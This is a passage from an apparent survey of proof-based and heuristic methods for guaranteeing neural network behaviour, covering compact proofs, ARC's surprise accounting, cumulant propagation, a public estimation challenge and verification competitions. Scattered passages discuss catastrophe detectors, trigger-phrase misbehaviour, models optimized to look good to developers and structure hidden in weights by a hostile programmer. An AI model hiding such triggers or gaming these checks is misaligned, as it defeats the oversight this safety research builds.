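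Gross recognizes that the browser argument works only if the property holds without exception. If a proof showed only that the browser prints without permission on at most 5% of web pages, attackers could still exploit those pages. The cubic bound also allows exceptions. Gross thinks that when the aim is to guarantee behaviour rather than to understand the network, it usually makes more sense to have an AI write ordinary code and prove that the code is correct.

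## Heuristic explanations of trained networks

The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical approaches to alignment, supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. To avoid assuming the worst about the parts of a network it can't explain, a proof would often have to show that they contain no hidden pattern, which is hard to do. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians have no reason to expect anything else.

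The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume a lack of structure by default instead of proving it. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate of 1/10 for the frequency of each digit.

### The presumption of independence

The basic assumption concerns products. For any two quantities X and Y,

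E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, measures how far X and Y tend to rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero, so that E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y], until someone points out a reason for a correlation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu made it the basis of a research program in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

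A small example circuit has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. One gate outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, a second outputs 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and the circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence puts the probability that the circuit outputs 1 at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. We revise this estimate once we notice that x₂ feeds both gates. The circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, so the correct probability is 1/8.

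The estimate of 1/16 was defeasible, and taking x₂ into account overturned it. No such discovery could overturn a proof based only on the two gates' averages, but that proof could establish only that the value lies between 0 and 1/4.

Researchers who study image networks already reason heuristically. If strong weights connect a neuron that detects curves to a neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the later neuron detects curves too. A proof would have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

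Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic explanation of the network that Gross and colleagues had trained to pick the largest of several numbers while he was visiting the Center. The explanation roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst values. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but unlike a proved lower bound, they can be too high.

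### Surprise accounting

Anyone can make up a heuristic explanation, so there has to be a way to tell a good one from a bad one. The length and tightness of a compact proof have no common unit. The Center's method, surprise accounting, measures the equivalents of both in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The total for an explanation is

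total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out. The second measures how improbable the observed behaviour is to someone who accepts the explanation.

The Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The top and bottom halves of the circuit have seven gates each and take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

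| What the explanation covers | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we model each of the 256 outputs as an independent fair coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits.

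The first clue is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

The second clue is in the NOT gates. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This holds for all 15 pairs, so stating it takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the paired signals in the first layer exact opposites. Someone who sees no pattern yet in the AND and OR gates would estimate that the correlation within each pair then halves with each layer, from −1 at the first to −0.125 at the final gate. Their estimate of the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE rises from 75% to 78.125%. This removes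 just over 15 bits, so on its own the clue barely makes up for the bits needed to state it.

The last clue, which makes the explanation worthwhile, is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half therefore computes the exact negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

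Barring coincidence, this circuit has no better explanation, because its builder chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it. More generally, the Center proposes comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there's no reason to expect a better explanation. When a network has only memorized a list of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation.

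The full explanation of this circuit happens to be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random, the best explanation would probably treat them as random, and nobody could prove that this was right.

### Competing with random sampling

Surprise accounting ranks explanations, but the Alignment Research Center still had no standard for when an estimate was accurate enough. In 2025 it decided that an estimate that uses a network's weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The Center's *Competing with sampling* describes what meeting this standard would be useful for.

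Suppose a developer builds a catastrophe detector, an automatic judge that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer trains the model to produce fewer catastrophic outputs, while a second process searches for distributions of inputs that produce more. Both processes need to know the probability of catastrophe on a given distribution. Sampling is hopeless for this if the probability is tiny. (The detector may also make mistakes, which better estimates of its verdicts don't fix.)

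Suppose someone looks inside the detector and finds that it reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model makes the three independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples give a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities, while estimating the joint probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. At a million samples per second, the first approach takes three seconds and the second more than 30,000 years.

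The danger is that one unusual circumstance could make all three conditions hold together. In this example, the true probability would then be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

The Center's general claim is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network architecture with weights θ, which takes two random inputs, c and x. The principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

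1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which means at most a constant times the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its average squared error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For ε = 0.01, G has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples, in about the same time.

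The input c prevents the explanation π from simply stating the right answer for G to copy. G has to estimate a different average for each c, and there are usually far too many averages to list in π. If c were 100 random bits, for example, π would need about 10³⁰ entries.

The principle requires G only to match sampling, because in some cases no method can do much better. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, of which only ten affect the output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. If the explanation identifies the ten bits, G can compute the exact average by checking all 1,024 settings. Sampling would take about 10,000 samples to distinguish the average from 50%. But if G has time for only 512 runs, its error is only a little smaller than the error from sampling.

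Matching sampling is also too weak a standard for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that guessing zero gives a tiny squared error when an event is rare enough. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of a million samples, the second condition allows a squared error of about 10⁻²⁴, while guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. The Center expects that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The safety case depends on this hope, which the principle alone doesn't imply.

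### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition, so the matching sampling principle is not yet a precise conjecture. The Center's working rule is that a mechanistic estimator never relies on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour, whether in the whole network, in any of its neurons, or in anything constructed from those neurons.

The rule can have odd results. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and the only explanation available suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no explanation of why the other million inputs would resemble these 100. If the network does always output 1, the Center believes that a short explanation for this exists, but the estimator can't return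 1 without it.

A mechanistic estimator can use random samples, so it can't be defined as one that takes none. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's views and not the whole organization's, includes an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, a sampler divides by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator may score the same 1,000 numbers, but it assumes that the remaining scores average zero, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004.

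The two methods perform the same operations up to the final division, and both use random numbers. They differ only in what they assume about the unscored numbers. This difference is hard to express as a property a computer could check. The Center says its researchers agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work, but an outsider verifying the third condition would have to rely on their judgement.

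The number-theory estimate assumes that the scores average about zero and that different numbers' scores are uncorrelated. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, and the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. The Center claims only that if such an assumption fails, it fails for a reason, and that someone could add this reason to the explanation.

The no-coincidence principle is the belief that whenever a mathematical object behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, some structure accounts for it. For example, a reversible circuit on five bits reorders the 32 possible inputs. If a random circuit is equally likely to produce any order, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in 32!, or about 1 in 10³⁵. Someone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

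The no-coincidence principle is plausible for objects like this, but it is a conjecture, and it guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that a developer can find it. The Center therefore has a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". Under this version, every training algorithm should have a corresponding explaining algorithm that tracks the training and builds up the explanation alongside it, in about the same amount of time. Training and explaining a model would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone, which the Center considers a small addition for the sake of avoiding catastrophe.

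### Estimating a random network without running it

The Center has a well-developed method only for untrained networks, whose weights are random. It had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling at this task, and the team then moved to the theory of simpler networks.

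In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer has a width of n neurons. A layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to each result. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights when the inputs are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

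The method, cumulant propagation, tracks how the *distribution* of signals changes from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The researchers choose a highest order K to track. For K = 2, the algorithm works as follows:

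1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
2. For each matrix of weights W, replace the list of means μ by Wμ and the table of covariances Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. For each activation function, treat the signals as normally distributed. Calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's output from the mean and variance of its input. Multiply each covariance between two neurons by a factor for each neuron that reflects how strongly its output responds to its input.
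4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, apply the last matrix, and return the means.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Two neurons receive signals that each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.1. After ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron whose input has mean 0 is active half the time, so its factor is 0.5 and the new covariance is about 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The next neuron receives 0.6 times the first output minus 0.4 times the second, so its input has a mean of 0.080 and a variance of about 0.165. Treating this input as normal gives an average output of 0.205 after ReLU, but the exact value is 0.177.

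The estimate is about 16% too high because the combination of two clipped signals is far from normally distributed. The method works best on wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of signals, because sums of many weakly related signals are close to normal. Tracking the third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects for much of the remaining difference from a normal distribution.

The algorithm separately calculates terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, as step 3 does for variances. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.06 for a width of 256, so its higher powers are tiny and the algorithm can drop them. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, so its powers don't shrink. For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one extra total from the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed both refinements, making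 the network wider no longer reduced the error.

### The theorem and the experiments

Random sampling with 1/ε² samples has a mean squared error of around ε² and takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of fixed depth with random weights, cumulant propagation achieves an error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. When K is at least 3, the algorithm can work throughout with a compressed form of the largest table of cumulants, which is about n times smaller. If ε² is also at most about 1/n², the running time falls to O(n/ε²). Apart from constant factors, this is 256 times faster than sampling for a network of width 256.

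This theorem establishes how accurate the estimates are on average over random networks, even though each estimate uses assumptions that nobody has proved for the network in question. The result is asymptotic in the width, and its proof requires polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but the researchers expect that they could extend the proof. For ReLU networks of realistic width, the evidence that the estimates are accurate is experimental.

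In the experiments, Wu and colleagues calculated nearly exact averages from about 17 billion samples per network and compared each method's error with them. At width 256 and with the same amount of computation, the compressed algorithms' squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. Spreading the samples out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the new algorithms often do worse than sampling because nobody has optimized the code.

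The algorithms' advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n, which fits their measurements. If this is right, doubling the depth multiplies the error bound by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Doubling the width as well would cancel the increase.

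Rare events are closer to what the Center cares about. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a signal exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the signal exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities of around two in a million, its typical error was less than 30%. That many samples would miss such an event in about 99% of attempts and, in the rest, overestimate its probability about a hundredfold. Cumulant propagation continued to beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly as low as two in 100 million.

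This result is impressive, but the event lies in the tail of a distribution that is already close to a bell curve, so an algorithm that describes the middle well has a fair chance of describing the tail. By contrast, if a trained model does something terrible only when it encounters a particular phrase, the middle of the distribution may contain no trace of that behavior.

Developers can also use the algorithm to train a network. Its estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a developer can adjust the weights to reduce the estimated loss (the score that training tries to minimize) without running any inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 this way to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, and it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the model doesn't learn to avoid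 it. Training on a good estimate would penalize the disaster even if it had never happened.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, the Center opened the problem to the public. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited contestants to write algorithms that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They offered at least $100,000 in prizes, some for the lowest error and some for the best idea. Contestants may have language models write their code. They may also use sampling, but Hilton and colleagues strongly expect the best possible algorithm to avoid it, and are confident that somebody can improve on their own methods.

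| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Budget in operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

AIcrowd runs the contest with the Center. Phase 1 opened on 18 June and brought the prize pool to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 closes on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

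In all three rounds, the budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network, so the rounds would be about equally hard for a sampler. They differ much more for cumulant propagation, whose conjectured error depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio is 1/32 in the warm-up, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. Phase 1 was therefore the strongest test of the Center's expectation, because its own method should be weakest there.

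*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, takes a different approach. It uses the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles their output, so the average over all inputs is a known constant times the average over a sphere. Cubature, a standard method, approximates such an average by evaluating the function at well-chosen points. An entry that relied only on this would be a refined form of sampling, because it would treat the chosen points as representative of the rest. The claim of near-optimality is the contestant's own. If methods of this kind won on deep networks, that would be evidence against the Center's expectation, though someone could still find a better mechanistic algorithm later.

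### What is still missing

Even a perfect algorithm for random networks would be only a first step. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the whole plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimator each time training changes the weights. The Center expects this step to be much harder and doesn't yet have a way to do it.

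Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, which is true of random networks but not necessarily of trained ones. In a trained network, a particular combination of, say, 12 neurons might be crucial, and an algorithm that stops at the fourth order would miss it. The estimator would need advice about which combinations to track. The Center has worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. In late 2025 it believed it could learn this advice during training, but it had only partly worked out how to turn the advice into an estimate.

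Researchers also don't know in what form to write down what a network has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View*, from June 2026, gives some kind of compression as its best guess. The advice might describe a more structured distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, and the estimator could then treat them much as it now treats random weights. For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle a very short description of the network. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the whole training, so the advice might have to include longer descriptions that take less time to run.

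The Alignment Research Center researcher calls many of these ideas half-baked and admits that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign. Heuristic explanations of large trained networks are therefore still a hope rather than an existing method.

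The theorem assumes inputs from a known normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Reasoning about the weights cannot determine how often users ask for help with homework, so some sampling is unavoidable. The Center is willing to sample the world because nothing has optimized it to look safe, whereas training has optimized the model to look good to its developers.

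In simple cases, an estimator is more accurate for the same number of samples if it uses them only to estimate the distribution of inputs. Suppose inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a function squares each input. If the true mean is 1, averaging the squares of T samples has an expected squared error of 6/T. Using the samples to estimate the mean, and calculating the average square from it, reduces the error to about 4/T. This requires knowing that the distribution is normal. Nobody knows what form the distribution of chatbot conversations takes, and the Center has spent very little time on the problem.

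The plan also needs a mathematical definition of what counts as good or catastrophic, much as guaranteed safe AI needs a safety specification. According to the June account, this is the most neglected part of the agenda. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold, but the Center is putting more effort into the core of its program. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director plans to focus on that core for six months and expects the organization to grow rapidly.

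Wu and colleagues point out that, if their general conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies, without having the networks play. Results on random networks provide little evidence that this is possible, because a random network has no strategy to understand.

### How much confidence an estimate earns

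An estimate for a wide random network deserves a good deal of confidence because of the method's record on such networks, not because of a search for structure in that particular network. If the mean squared error over random networks is ε², at most 1% of them can have an error of more than 10ε, since a larger share would push the mean above ε². But training doesn't pick weights at random, so a trained network could easily be in that 1%.

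For a trained network, confidence in an estimate has to come from the search for structure that would change it. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ deserves little confidence if an engineer spent an afternoon looking for links between the three conditions, and more if an automatic search with as much computing power as the training found none. The search must be able to find any structure that training could have produced. Searching only the finished weights may not be enough, because training or a hostile programmer could leave structure there that is infeasible to recover afterwards. The Center therefore wants the explaining algorithm to follow the training from the beginning.

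Tests can help expose a missed link between the conditions, but passing them falls far short of confirming the estimate. Suppose a developer runs ten million random inputs through the catastrophe detector. If the three conditions are independent, each pair should hold together on one input in a trillion, so even one input on which two of them hold would be strong evidence against independence. If no such input turns up, the 3/n rule for clean tests only puts the probability for each pair below about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 300,000 times the estimate.

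The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle would provide firmer support if someone proved it for a real architecture and training method. The developer would then know, without checking any particular explanation, that the estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training. They could still be inaccurate for the particular model the developer trains. The error condition would also have to be much stricter than matching sampling, because guessing zero is enough to match sampling on the rarest events.

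An outsider would find the explanation hard to check. Suppose the training process tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The explaining algorithm can observe this and record that the network is an unlucky draw, but it can't include a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the record without checking it. The Alignment Research Center considers a version in which the estimator verifies such claims. That version would have to allow the estimator more time by a factor equal to the length of θ, or at least a billion times as much computation for a network with a billion weights.

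## Whether proof can scale, and whether less than proof is enough

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations both have to deal with the parts of a network that nobody can explain. A proof has to hold even if those parts behave as badly as possible, while a heuristic explanation relies on a search for hidden structure. The sharpest disagreement among the four programs is over whether such a search can ever replace a proof.

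### Two answers about nearly the same network

The one direct comparison involves small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimates how well one such network performs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this network as the model that Gross and colleagues studied, but the main experiment by Gross and colleagues used networks that take four numbers, while Wu's takes ten distinct numbers.

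Wu also scores by "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, while Gross and colleagues count each answer as right or wrong. Their follow-up experiment with ten numbers is the closest match, but the comparison is still rough.

Wu's method makes a separate estimate for each possible largest number from 1 to 64, then averages them:

1. Work out the distribution of the attention scores for the largest number and for a typical smaller one.
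2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the smaller numbers' scores as independent.
3. Add up the points that each possible answer receives from four sources, again treating the sources as independent.
4. Convert the points into a probability for the right answer.

The method stores each distribution as ten values, one for each tenth of the distribution. To add two quantities, it forms all 100 sums, sorts them, and averages them in groups of ten. At least one of the independence assumptions is false. Step 3 treats the largest share of attention as independent of the smaller ones, but the shares add up to 1, so when the largest shrinks, more is left for the others.

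| Method | Result | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic estimate | 0.99992 | 0.99990 |
| Cubic proof | at least 0.914 | about 0.9988 |
| Sub-cubic proof | at least 0.674 | about 0.9988 |
| Cheapest sub-cubic proof | at least 0.390 | about 0.9988 |

The figures for the proofs are averages over 151 networks. The cubic proof guarantees only that the error rate is at most 8.6%, about 70 times the true rate. The network used for the estimate is nearly perfect, so a program that always returned 1 would also have looked far better than the proof, since it would have been off by only 0.0001.

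In a second, more informative test, Wu made 100 copies of the network and added random noise to every weight, which made the copies worse by varying amounts. The estimates tracked the true scores but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimates are the wrong kind of error for safety. If an operator required a score of 97%, a copy that really scored 95% could pass with an estimate of 97.5%. Using any of the proofs instead would prevent this mistake, but it would also mean rejecting almost every good network.

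### Proving that nothing is there

The Alignment Research Center's case against proof is that it is hard to show that something contains no hidden pattern. Besides the digits of π, it cites the Collatz conjecture, also unproved, which says that if you start from any positive integer and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1.

The analogy with π is weaker than it looks, because the unproved claim that a tenth of π's digits are zeros covers infinitely many digits, while a network with a finite list of possible inputs is a finite object. A computer can prove that the first million decimal digits of π contain 99,959 zeros by calculating them, and somebody could in principle prove any fact about such a network by running it on every input. The important question for networks is whether a *short* proof exists, and the difficulty of proving the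 claim about π doesn't answer it.

Absence of structure isn't always hard to prove. The number 0.123456789101112… is formed by writing the whole numbers one after another behind a decimal point. In 1933, David Champernowne proved that in the long run a tenth of its digits are zeros. The proof is manageable because he chose the digits by a simple rule, which nobody did for π.

Proof advocates hope to do something similar with networks. Gross gave Filan an example in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a network can use them to store many features with little interference. Confirming this with little computation is hard, because the obvious method compares every pair, and a million features make about 500 billion pairs. If training arranged the directions by a systematic rule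 instead, one argument about the rule might prove a limit on the interference between all of them. Gross had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

So ARC's argument is strong for networks produced by ordinary training, but much weaker for networks trained to allow proofs about their behavior. We don't yet know how much capability a network would lose through such training, and few people would use one that performed much worse than its rivals.

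The proofs would also have to be very short. For a network with a trillion weights, a proof that uses each weight once takes about 10¹² steps. A proof whose length grew with the square of the number of weights would take 10²⁴ steps, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. If the length grew with the cube, the proof would take 10³⁶ steps, which is infeasible. In the experiment with ten numbers, though, the shortest proofs certified an accuracy of only 39%.

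As a compromise for handling the noise, Filan suggested multiplying out a random selection of entries in a large table instead of bounding all of them. This works even if an enemy chose the weights, because it relies on the tester picking entries at random, not on the weights being random. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word parts has an attention table with 2.5 billion entries. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries are all small, the 3/n rule for clean tests shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the entries are large.

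But 0.1% of the table is 2.5 million entries. That may be good enough for a claim about average accuracy, but it doesn't help with a rare failure that depends on a handful of those entries. Gross liked the idea and pictures a hybrid in which researchers prove what they can about the structured parts and use sampling or heuristic arguments for the rest.

### What verification tools can do

Most formal verification of neural networks doesn't involve interpretability. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on 25 sets of problems. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

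The best tools calculate limits on what each layer can output. Suppose one neuron outputs x, another outputs −x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a range from −2 to 2, though the sum is always 0. The tools avoid this by describing each output as a function of the input, so that x and −x cancel. But their limits still become loose at any ReLU that might be on or off. The tool then splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and keeps splitting until it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time. A network with 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good tools usually need far fewer.

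These are some of the problems that the organizers set, which isn't to say that any tool solved them all:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Limited changes to one or more pixels leave the label unchanged |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
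| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network obeys ten rules about when to advise a turn |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right class |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states |

The transformers matter most, since language models are transformers too. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. Researchers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

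The sentence problems are less like chatbots than they sound, because the proof covers only a small classifier. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The guarantee therefore depends on the box containing the numbers for every rewording that matters.

A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger than the largest network in the table, but the kind of property proved is a bigger problem than the size. Most of the image properties are local. A proof that small changes to one photograph don't alter its label doesn't apply to other photographs. Proofs that cover a whole range of situations mostly concern networks with very few inputs. The aircraft networks have five, and the networks with safety certificates have between two and six.

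Sasaki (2026) reports on a related contest for closed-loop systems, where a network repeatedly steers a physical system and the tool must also model how that system moves. Four tools competed on 12 benchmarks. This is close to a small-scale version of guaranteed safe AI, and it depends on the world model in the same way.

Verification tools also make mistakes. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one in a million for rounding, the runner-up had 2,425 correct results and 17 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had no such faulty results. Some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another.

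The competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that another program could check, though the organizers want this in the longer term. Until then, confidence in a "verified" network depends partly on the tool's track record, the kind of evidence that proof was meant to replace.

### What stronger AI provers change

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

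AI provers could turn Gross and colleagues' handwritten arguments into checked ones and try thousands of ways to bound noise that no person has had time to try. If a shortage of skilled labour were the only obstacle, this would almost settle whether proof can scale, but a prover can find a short proof only if one exists.

One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the difference with networks that have one hidden layer and are built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. A network can produce a forbidden output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes its formula true. One bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but proving it safe requires ruling out every assignment, and 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ of them.

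Some formulas of this type have short proofs, but most complexity theorists believe that others have none in any system of logic (the conjecture that NP differs from coNP). If they are right, some networks are perfectly safe but have no proof of safety short enough for a person or AI to write down.

Trained networks may be much easier to prove things about than these artificial ones. Gross points out that a network which generalizes can't be treating every input as a special case, which makes shorter proofs possible. That is a good reason to expect a short account of what the network mainly does, but it gives little reason to expect a short proof that whatever the account leaves out is harmless. Those omitted parts ruined the bounds that took the least compute to check.

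OpenAI's manuscripts provide little evidence on this point, because mathematicians tend to work on statements that they suspect are true for a reason. A billion small errors in a particular network may never add up to a large one, but the reason, if there is one, may be too long to write down.

A direct test would be to give a strong prover the largest-of-four networks and have it look for a proof as short as the sub-cubic one that matches the cubic proof's bound. If it found one, the limit would have been human ingenuity. If many attempts failed, this would be modest evidence that no such proof exists. The same prover might also be good at finding hidden structure, which would help heuristic explanations.

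### How true arguments can mislead

Leaving a fact out can make a heuristic estimate wrong, but it can only weaken a proven bound.

Suppose an estimator outputs a failure rate of 1% for a model, and ten further facts would change that estimate. Five would each double it and five would each halve it, so considering all ten leaves it at 1%. A developer who mentions only the five reassuring facts gets 1% divided by 32, or about 0.03%, using only true arguments.

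A good estimator would have to discount the arguments because they all point one way. ARC looks for a rule of this kind in its work on what it calls the principle of unpredictable errors. The idea comes from ordinary probability, where nobody can expect new evidence to lower their estimate. If a developer's next argument will predictably lower the estimate, the estimate should already be lower, or the argument should count for less. ARC left open how to formalize the principle correctly, and it describes a heuristic estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm".

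Heuristic explanations therefore have no set rules like those a Lean checker applies to proofs, and even honest choices affect the answer. Wu found that storing each distribution in more than ten values consistently gives a lower estimate, and the theory doesn't determine the right number of values. He isn't worried about selective arguments in this case, because the method has few settings to adjust and he didn't choose his changes by looking at its performance. That's reasonable, but an outsider has to take his word for how he chose his changes. Wu also strongly suspects that the explanation contains more surprise than ARC's accounting would allow.

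Surprise accounting is supposed to expose bad explanations, but it needs an observed behaviour to explain. A reader asked ARC where this would come from when nobody yet knows whether the model ever misbehaves. ARC suggested explaining why the model rarely misbehaves on a set of samples, then using that explanation to estimate how unlikely misbehaviour is.

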